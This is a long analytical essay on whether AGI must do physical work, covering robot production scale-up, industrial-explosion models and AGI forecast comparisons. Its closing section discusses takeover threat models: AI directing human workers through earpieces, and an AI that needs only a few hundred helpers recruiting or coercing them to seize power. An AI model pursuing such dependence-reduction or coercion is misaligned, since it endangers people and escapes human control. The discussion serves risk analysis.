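The two-input example holds physical work fixed, but cognitive AI could increase it without new robots, for example by guiding people through manual tasks. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* reports that one of its authors repaired household plumbing by sending photographs to Claude and following its advice. Plumbers are paid partly for their knowledge, which a chatbot can supply to a novice. It can't supply manual skill, so its advice helps more with replacing a valve than with plastering a ceiling.

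AI could also free people to do physical work. If half of all labour is cognitive and AI took over all of it, the displaced workers could in principle double the supply of physical labour. With *s* = 0.5, unlimited cognitive work and twice as much physical work would raise output to four times its original level, compared with twice if the supply of physical labour stayed the same. That is an upper limit, since many office workers would be slower than experienced builders or unable to do the job at all.

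A company can also redesign a task so that it needs less handling. Amazon did this when it built storage pods and compartments around its Vulcan arm. Builders could assemble whole rooms in a factory, where robots work better than on a muddy site. In the model, such redesign raises *s* because planning and engineering replace some manual labour. Over decades, as companies replace buildings and equipment, *s* might therefore be much higher than over a year or two.

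Existing machines could do more too. Most of the world's 5 million industrial robots follow scripts, and reprogramming them is often too expensive for small batches. AI that wrote the scripts and handled exceptions might make small batches worthwhile. If better programming and scheduling raised the output of physical work by 30%, the limit on total output would also rise by 30%.

These changes take time. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe a study of tens of thousands of US manufacturers in which adopting AI at first reduced productivity by an average of 1.3 percentage points, with recovery over about four years. Office workers in another study saved time on email within a six-month trial. Cost can also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual tasks, such as inspection, that computers can already do. It found that for many of these tasks, employing people would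 remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Demand might also shift towards physical work as people grow richer. Thompson and colleagues note that people with higher incomes spend more of their money on healthcare, entertainment and education. Much of healthcare is physical work, and it could become a larger part of the economy just as AI makes other things cheap. That would make the bottleneck worse, although some of the extra spending would go on digital services.

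### Whether AI research needs physical work

AI research matters more to AGI timelines than most other work. If AI research can speed up without robots, software could meet the cognitive definition of AGI long before robots can do most physical jobs. If physical work holds the research back, software and robots will advance more closely together.

Most AI research is digital. A researcher, human or AI, can write a program, train a network and examine the results without doing any physical work. But the experiments require chips and electricity. The formula for output also applies here, with *C* as the amount of research thinking and *P* as the computing power available for experiments. With *s* = 0.5, unlimited AI researchers using today's chips would only double the pace of research. With *s* = 0.8, they could make it up to 16 times as fast. Researchers who expect software to improve itself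 very rapidly are in effect assuming either that *s* is high or that better algorithms will let the same chips run many more useful experiments.

The second assumption has some support. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. More efficient hardware contributed only a factor of 45. But developers were also spending far more on computing during those years, which probably helped them find the better algorithms. The estimate doesn't show how many they would have found with a fixed supply of chips.

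Increasing that supply takes a lot of physical work. Construction workers and electricians build data centres, and chip plants need technicians to install and maintain their machines. Sartor and colleagues found that language models could complete a smaller share of tasks in construction than in any other kind of work they studied. But construction and maintenance don't have to wait for robots, because people already do this work and companies can hire more of them. A shortage of electricians might delay a data centre by months, which would slow AI research without making it depend on progress in robotics.

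Laboratory experiments matter more for hardware than for software. An AI system could propose a new material for chips in minutes, but someone would still have to make a sample and test it. Such experiments could become more important as existing methods reach their limits. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If software progress also slowed, AI developers would depend more on laboratories and chip plants.

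In a second version of his model, Restrepo lets computers automate science, again assuming that they can do any physical part of it. In the long run, output then grows at this rate:

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/*β*)

The higher *β* is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. If *β* = 2 and computing power grows by 20% a year, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. That is extremely fast, but growth doesn't keep accelerating unless the growth of computing power does too. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so the model leaves out how quickly people or robots could build more chips. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model the production of computing power instead.

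AI software can probably advance well ahead of robots, because AI research needs human hands mostly to build and maintain hardware, and there are already people to do that. Physical work constrains robotics research more than any other part of AI research. An AI system can produce many designs and control programs, but someone eventually has to test them on real objects, which takes time and sometimes breaks the robot.

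## How fast robots could be built and put to work

If a company released software tomorrow that could guide a robot through most manual jobs, it could copy the software in minutes, but factories would still have to build most of the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate the annual production rate the world could reach by the end of 2030 if a leap in robots' abilities created enormous demand at the end of 2027.

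| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable rate, end of 2030 | Plausible rate, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | about 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and it leaves out any help from the new robots themselves.

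Humanoid production is already growing quickly. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. But Denain and Rivière think the trend is unreliable, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of only half a million in 2030. As a market forecast, this doesn't assume the sudden leap in demand that Epoch's figures depend on.

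### Wartime production, factories and gears

Denain and Rivière first looked at how production responded to wars. US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor increased 1.4- to 2.2-fold.

To apply this to humanoids, they assume that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Three years of wartime acceleration would give:

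200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 33 million a year

The rounded estimate is between 10 and 30 million. The comparison with wartime production could make this too high, because governments at war can order car companies to make tanks, or too low, because demand for a machine that replaces manual workers could be larger than any army's.

The estimates in the table are lower because they allow for the time needed to build factories. With unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so finding workers is not the main problem.

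Tesla converted a car line to robot production within six months, but reaching full output is expected to take much longer. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the last Model S and Model X cars left the line in Fremont, California, in early May, and that Tesla was making its Optimus humanoid there by October. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* says the space is meant for a million robots a year. Tesla hasn't said how many it has made, and reaching its target of 20,000 a week will take at least a year, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). About 10,000 parts still need debugging.

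The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Epoch's calculation needs six planetary reducers, the type used in joints such as the hip, and suppliers make about 3 million a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

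A calculation for a second type, used in elbows, gives the same limit. Both calculations assume that humanoid makers get the entire world supply, so the real limit today is lower. Tesla aims to build twice the calculated number of robots on its Fremont line alone.

Suppliers can make more reducers, since these don't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could increase it 10 to 30 times. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors and similar devices) in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Making more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would probably require simpler hands.

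In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd is more optimistic, suggesting that converted car factories could allow production to reach a billion robots within five years, though he says it could take much longer. One reader objected that the bottleneck is usually getting materials to factories rather than the factories themselves. The reducer shortage supports this objection, because converting a car plant doesn't increase the supply of gears.

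### When the total would pass one billion

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Todd's essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, estimated that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. If robot production also doubled every year after 2030, the total after *n* years would be:

total = output in 2030 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)

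Starting with 10 million in 2030, the total after seven years is 1.27 billion, so it passes one billion in 2036. Starting with 2 million, it passes one billion in 2038. Having a fifth as many robots at the start causes a delay of only about two years. (Epoch's figures are rates reached at the end of 2030, so using them would make both dates about half a year later.)

The growth rate matters more. If output started at 10 million robots in 2030 and doubled every two years instead of every year, the total would not reach a billion until 2040. Doubling every year would also be difficult. The world would have to make 640 million humanoids in 2036, which would take about 1,300 factories the size of the one in Texas, half of them new that year.

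These totals ignore wear, but wear makes little difference while production is doubling, because most robots are new. If each lasted three years, 88% of those ever made would still be working at the end of 2036. Wear matters more once growth stops. Keeping a billion such robots in service would require 333 million replacements a year.

A billion robots could also do more work than a billion people, because each robot could work more hours. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year at human speed does as much as 2.5 people working 2,000 hours each. At that rate, 400 million robots could replace a billion full-time workers, and the faster scenario passes 400 million robots in 2035.

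### Cost per hour

Humanoids have become much cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, Unitree's humanoids sold for about $82,600 on average in 2023 but only about $23,000 in 2025, a drop of 72%. Some of the drop may come from selling smaller models. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti says his laboratory paid about $1 million in the mid-2000s for a machine whose equivalent now costs around $50,000.

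*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This leaves out the cost of repairs and computing, and assumes the robot works as fast as a person. The table uses illustrative figures to show how much such details matter, and assumes that repairs over the robot's life cost half its purchase price.

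| | Favourable case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Hours before it wears out | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Purchase and repairs, per hour | $3 | $30 |
| Computing, per hour | $1 | $10 |
| Speed compared with a person | 100% | 60% |
| Cost of work a person does in an hour | $4 | $67 |

Electricity adds only cents. In the favourable case, the robot easily undercuts a worker who costs $30 an hour, but not one who costs $3. In the cautious case, it costs more than either worker. If the cautious robot lasted 15,000 hours, its cost would fall to about $33 an hour, so durability can matter as much as price.

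The $10 for computing is Todd's estimate, based on the price of OpenAI's o1 model. Astra would cost far more now, since it used $12.72 of computing in about four minutes in Robocurve's improved bottle test, or roughly $190 an hour. A robot run entirely by such a model would cost more than the worker even if the body were free, though a small network inside the robot could do most of the work much more cheaply.

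### Robots that build robots

Epoch's estimates are for factories run by human workers. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble copies of itself could exist in less than two years. If robots could also build factories, mine ore and make parts, production would no longer depend on the number of human workers.

Davidson and Hadshar call this process an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates how fast it could go, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other industry. Machine makers buy steel, for example, and steelmakers buy ore and electricity. Binder replaces human labour in the tables with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the whole economy could grow if it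 reinvested everything it made. Assuming production methods stay as they are, he finds that every $100 of equipment could produce new equipment at a rate of about $70 a year, after replacing what wore out. Because the new equipment would also produce more equipment, the stock would double in about a year. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take about 20 months.

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow that fast immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition and finds that energy production, the slowest essential industry to expand, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. In the model, there are about 20 million robots around year 4 and hundreds of millions by year 8 if factories run day and night.

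Those numbers are no higher than simple yearly doubling would produce, which is 630 million robots by the end of 2035, eight years after Epoch's imagined surge in demand. Robots' own labour may therefore be what keeps production doubling for that long. Final assembly would need little of that labour, since by Epoch's ratios 2.6 to 7.7 million factory workers could build 640 million humanoids a year. Robots would help more in the mines, power stations and parts factories that supply the assembly plants.

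In a simpler version of the model, even a small investment could matter. If investors put 13% of national output into a self-reproducing robot industry every year, total output would double in about five years. At 0.1%, doubling would take only about twelve years, because the industry would soon supply most of its own investment.

The calculation depends on robots being able to do all the work. Binder argues that an AI capable of every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote work and robot control both require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-pronged hooks that have no sense of touch. A machine doesn't need fingers to weld, because engineers can mount the torch on its arm.

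These examples are good evidence that simple bodies can do more under better control, but weaker evidence that today's robot bodies can do everything. An arm in a factory can receive each part in a convenient position, but a robot repairing an old pump may have to loosen a bolt it can't see, behind pipes that leave little room for its hand. New factories could use modules that slide out for easier repair, but existing factories would need people for longer.

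Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that predictions of very fast progress in robotics rarely specify what has to be solved. Binder answers this criticism better than most, but his growth rates assume that robots can take over all the labour, so they show how fast an automated economy could expand without showing whether one will exist. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly argues that Binder's analyses show explosive growth is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

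Binder replies that a few tasks robots can't do would not matter much at first. If people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone could move to those tasks. But this depends on the fraction being small. Handling objects takes up 36.3% of US labour time, and if robots could do none of it, the same calculation would allow less than threefold growth.

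### Materials, energy, repairs and regulation

Running out of metal is probably the weakest objection. As mines use up the best ore, they need more equipment to extract each tonne. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy. In one of the model's faster scenarios, that would lower the growth rate from 0.788 to about 0.768 a year, adding about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. One reader was more worried about gold, which electronics makers need, and another thought chip production might be the bottleneck because its equipment takes a long time to make. The average for mining doesn't rule out either problem.

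A material can also be scarce for political reasons. Tesla's problems with Optimus include limits on the supply of rare-earth magnets from China. More mines and processing plants elsewhere could solve this, but building them would take longer than the few months needed to convert a car factory.

Energy is a larger obstacle. Binder assumes about 1 kilowatt per robot, so a billion robots running continuously would use as much electricity as a thousand large power stations produce. Building everything else would take more energy. He calculates that quadrupling the economy by present methods would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If countries switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power, the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. And if a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on such panels can't double in less than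 about eight months, however many robots it has.

Repairs could cause more trouble in the first few years, because nobody knows how long humanoids will last in hard daily use. Teslarati reports that Elon Musk expects work on Optimus's reliability and service life to continue until the end of 2027. In *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026), AgiBot, which has made 20,000 robots, says that building a prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are "entirely separate challenges". Robots might eventually repair one another, but until they can, a larger fleet needs more human technicians.

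Regulation could delay robots much more in some places than in others. Binder argues that if one state banned them, investment would go to its neighbours, and that a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. This is persuasive for factories, which can make goods in one place and sell them in another, but less so for nursing, house repairs and much of construction, which have to be done where the patients or buildings are. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but those years could be a large part of the time it takes to automate physical work once the software exists.

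## How forecasts change when AGI must do physical work

Binder could call a few years a rounding error because published dates for AGI differ by decades. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they also use "AGI" to mean different achievements. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, discusses OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It isn't clear whether that covers manual work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 48.9% of US labour time requires only a computer, so an AI without a body would fall just short of "most". If cameras and drones could take over the work that only requires sensing or moving around, the share would rise to 63.7%.

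### AGI with and without a robot

The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions about two versions of AGI. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well in school mathematics and learn an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. None of these tasks requires a robot. Under the rules given in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a "general" AI also has to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, using suitable robot hardware.

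The table shows how the median forecasts have moved. The earliest pair comes from 2025 copies of two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years 6 months |
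| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The general version is also harder in ways that don't involve robots, so the gap doesn't measure how much longer robots will take. The system must also average at least 90% on questions from many subjects and pass a two-hour Turing test that includes pictures and sound as well as text, with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The Turing test alone could delay the date, because companies have little reason to train a model to hide that it is a machine. The models Xu and colleagues questioned kept answering that they had no body.

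Adding criteria also pushes the date back even if none of them is especially hard. Suppose a system has to meet four independent criteria, and its chance of meeting each one by 2030 is 50%. Its chance of meeting all four by then is:

0.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.06

Real criteria aren't independent, since a better model usually does better on all of them, so the true effect is smaller.

The robot criterion is also much easier to meet than the physical definition of AGI. Metaculus accepts a single demonstration, so a robot that built one model car but failed to build the next would apparently still count.

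The forecasts for general AI are also unstable. In February 2026, the median in Longterm Wiki's copy was April 2033, and the date moved forward by almost two years between July and October. Astra's robot results appeared during those months and may have persuaded some forecasters. But the date for weakly general AI also moved forward by nearly a year, so the robot results probably don't explain the whole change.

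AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found that wording had a much larger effect. It asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

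The task and occupation definitions both include physical work, so that can't explain the 69-year gap between their forecasts. It is also odd that the occupation forecast is later, since an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Perhaps people asked about tasks think of puzzles and paperwork, while people asked about occupations think of nurses and judges. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

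AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought success had a given probability, and others gave the probability of success by a given year. Someone who names 2050 as the year for a 50% chance might still give less than 50% when asked about 2050. The survey is too old to show what researchers expect after the progress of 2026, but it is good evidence that readers can't use a single survey date to separate researchers' views about robots from the effect of how the question was asked.

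Some forecasts give late dates for AGI even when it doesn't have to do physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Under the survey's definition, AGI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

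Those years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. That is 27 years later than Metaculus's date for an AI that has to build a model car.

The experts may be too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time, and METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But their definition of AGI is demanding, since a single office occupation that proved hard to automate would be enough to delay it.

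The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone that also needs no robot. It calls this milestone the "automated coder", reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's spring 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder wouldn't have to be good at law or sales, so AGI on the cognitive definition could still come much later even if this forecast is right.

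### Dates for robots

Alongside their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière worked with Metaculus on a series of questions about what robots will be able to do. The table gives the estimates on Metaculus in mid-October 2026. The first two questions require a commercially available robot.

| Robots can do this on their own | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Build IKEA furniture | November 2029 | 32 |
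| Build a personal computer | February 2030 | 23 |
| Build a small house | August 2032 | 16 |

So few people answered that one or two more could move these dates. The estimate for computers on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had been August 2030 in June. The dates are also ambitious, because Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly at the earliest research stage in February. That would leave less than four years to get from robots that can do fragments of the job to a commercial product.

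Comparing these estimates with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doesn't show how far robots will lag, because the two groups contain different people with different general views of AI. Taken together, their dates would have robots building houses 18 years before AI could outperform professionals in every kind of office work, an order hardly anyone expects.

Forecasts for robots also depend on the question's wording. The October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) gives July 2041 for a publicly available robot that can change a baby's diaper reliably and safely. The same copy gives August 2032 for a reliable, general household robot, with the middle half of the forecast between 2029 and 2038. Changing a diaper is a much smaller job than building a house, but nobody will sell a robot that does it successfully only 95% of the time.

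Forecasters have become more optimistic about cheap robots that can learn. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. The probability rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the forecast depends mostly on whether robots can learn from video. A robot could meet these criteria without being reliable enough to replace a worker.

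Brooks is far more pessimistic. Companies such as Figure and Tesla want to build humanoids that can take over manual jobs and do them as well as people for less money. In September 2025, he wrote that expecting this "any time within decades is pure fantasy thinking", though many others were predicting it within two years. Like the humanoid companies, he has a commercial interest in the answer. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why anyone would bother with them when humanoids are coming.

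Brooks's view is more compatible with the Metaculus dates than it sounds. A robot with simple grippers might build a bookcase in 2029 even if no humanoid could take over a carpenter's job by then. Brooks expects there to be plenty of humanoids in 15 years, but he thinks they won't look like people or like today's models.

Brooks also argues that technologies such as electrification and container shipping needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the economy. This is a useful warning against treating a demonstration as the start of mass automation, but it may not apply to machines that can build and install more of themselves.

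Past forecasts give some reason to distrust early dates for robots. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares an old survey of AI experts with what happened later. The experts expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but DYNA's robots still fold napkins at roughly 60% of human speed. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They were also too optimistic about a software task, playing the video game Angry Birds, so their excess optimism wasn't limited to physical work.

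### If AI does the robotics research

The arrival dates of AGI and capable robots may be linked. If AI takes over research, it can work on robotics, and problems that would have taken human engineers 20 years might take it far less time. On this view, AGI that meets the cognitive definition comes first, and capable robots follow soon after.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of any field. At adequacy, AI could just about keep the field going without people. At parity, losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. At supremacy, human help only makes the results worse, as it does with chess programs. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year.

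By parity, she says, AI would in effect have millions of researchers working on it rather than thousands. She expects them to produce systems that learn new skills, including control of robots, from orders of magnitude less data. If so, the data gap would matter much less. Scale AI's collection reduced Goldberg's ratio to about 9,000, and an AI that learned from a hundredth of the data would reduce it to 90. The remaining work would mostly be making robots and deploying AI in enough places.

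*The Industrial Explosion* forecasts a similar order. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would come first, and physical industry would follow, more slowly to begin with. Industry would then speed up AI by supplying more energy and chips.

How much time automated research would save depends on how much robotics research has to happen in the physical world. Let *T* be the time a problem would take human engineers, *f* the share of that time that goes on physical work, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up the rest:

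new time = *T* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

For a 20-year problem with a quarter of the time in physical work, AI that does everything else ten times as fast gives:

20 × (0.25 + 0.75/10) = 6.5 years

If a quarter of a 20-year project is physical work and AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the project still takes just over five years. If half the time is physical, speeding up the other half tenfold gives 11 years, and no further speed-up can bring the total below ten. This calculation treats the physical share as fixed, but AI could lower it by choosing better experiments, improving simulators or testing a thousand robots at once.

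Some tests would still be slow, even with a more capable designer. Testing a wire to Reflex's target of 20 million bends takes 231 days at one bend a second. Engineers can bend the wires faster or test many designs side by side, but they can't find out in an afternoon how three years of ordinary wear would affect them.

Much of the remaining work seems to be software, since Wang and colleagues and Robocurve both got much better results in tests of Astra by changing only the software around it. An automated coder could presumably try thousands of such changes, at least in simulation. Code is less likely to give a robot hand durable fingers or a good sense of touch, which Brooks considers essential.

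The argument also depends on automated research, and forecasters who expect short timelines are unsure when that will arrive. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about double the earlier estimate. The author's confidence has grown most for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Folding a stranger's laundry is harder to check than code, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied failed at the open-ended part of research.

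If this order is right, AI would automate office work first and most manual work within perhaps five to ten years. Until then, AI would depend on people for physical work. Any wage premium of the kind Restrepo describes for plumbers would be brief, and a teenager who chose a trade to avoid competition from AI could lose that advantage before turning 30.

### If software and robots arrive together

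Some robot developers have argued that general AI with and without a body should arrive at roughly the same time, because both face the same engineering problems. A robot that flips a switch can't be sure the light came on. A software agent faces similar uncertainty when it orders a taxi or handles a complaint, because those actions have effects outside the computer. Both have to judge whether they can handle a situation, predict an action's effects before taking it, and learn from enormous records of earlier attempts. A solution to any of these problems could help both.

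Astra's improvement across several abilities offers some support for this. It was far better than GPT-5.5 at controlling robots, and it also made large gains in games and mathematics. Vision-language-action models built on web-trained networks also benefit from progress in AI outside robotics.

But cognitive and physical skills may reach a human level at different times despite their shared progress. Astra is still far better at mathematics than at manipulation. The developers who expected both to arrive together also assumed that the hardware was ready, but the record of robot hands in industry gives little support for that assumption.

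AGI on the cognitive definition and robots that can do physical work could still arrive together if the first takes a long time. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, engineers would have more than 20 years to improve robots. People who expect cognitive AGI in 2028 have to believe either that the robots will come later or that they will improve extraordinarily fast.

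If AI became able to do remote and physical work at about the same time, workers would have less time to adjust than if either came first. Someone who lost an office job couldn't count on finding manual work, since robots would be learning that too. AI could also do physical tasks without human help almost as soon as it could do any remote job, although factories might be making only a few million humanoid robots a year then.

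### If robots lag by decades

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* compares forecasts by Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee for "self-sufficient AI", which could maintain and expand itself if every human died. It would have to run mines, power stations and chip plants as well as data centres. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening, and his median forecast is 50 years. Both use the same definition, so their disagreement can't be explained by wording.

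Lee's evidence is what happened to robots that already worked. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where Starship's robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were delivering lunch. He expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but most places still don't have them. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects that repairs, human help and low profits all played a part. He also cites self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

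Lee thinks humanoids will need 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. That estimate is not especially slow, since even if annual production doubled every year from the 16,000 humanoids of 2025, it would take about 13 years to reach 100 million and 16 to reach a billion. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore come before that expansion starts, while engineers work on hands, batteries and parts that last. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn out.

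Cotra thinks today's humanoids are useless mainly because of their "brains", and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make many existing robots useful at once, including those from the growth in production that has already begun. The teleoperation evidence supports her view on individual household tasks, but gives it little support on durability, where Lee's case is strongest and companies publish very little.

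They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers knew unwritten details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for machines that an AI can experiment on cheaply, but a failed experiment in a chip plant can be expensive.

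Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their mind. Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stopped improving, which it clearly didn't in 2026. Lee would expect a shorter one if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, even if they had poor hands, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Shipments did grow quickly in 2026, but most of the robots went to shows, research and data collection, so by Lee's standard they aren't yet strong evidence for a shorter wait.

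If the lag is long, automation would stop short of whole jobs for many years. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of a task while a person carries parts to them, unloads the truck or fixes what breaks. Production could still grow enormously, as in Binder's example, where one task in 20 still needs people. Income from office work could fall long before automation threatened most manual workers.

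### How many human hands AI would need

An AI doesn't need robots to affect the physical world if people will follow its instructions. *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage, before fully automatic factories. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI assigns them. Lee thinks this will be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, though he hopes people would refuse.

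Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would still be needed for physical work. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Someone also has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

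The number of human workers an AI needs matters to people who worry that AI could seize power or cause human extinction. An AI that depended on tens of millions of workers would lose its own support if it killed them, and it would be vulnerable if they stopped work. One that needed only a few hundred might find enough volunteers or force enough people to help. So the danger could rise well before AI is fully self-sufficient. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers full self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years.

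Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to count the people still needed at each step of the supply chain, from mines to power stations and chip plants, and track how those numbers change.
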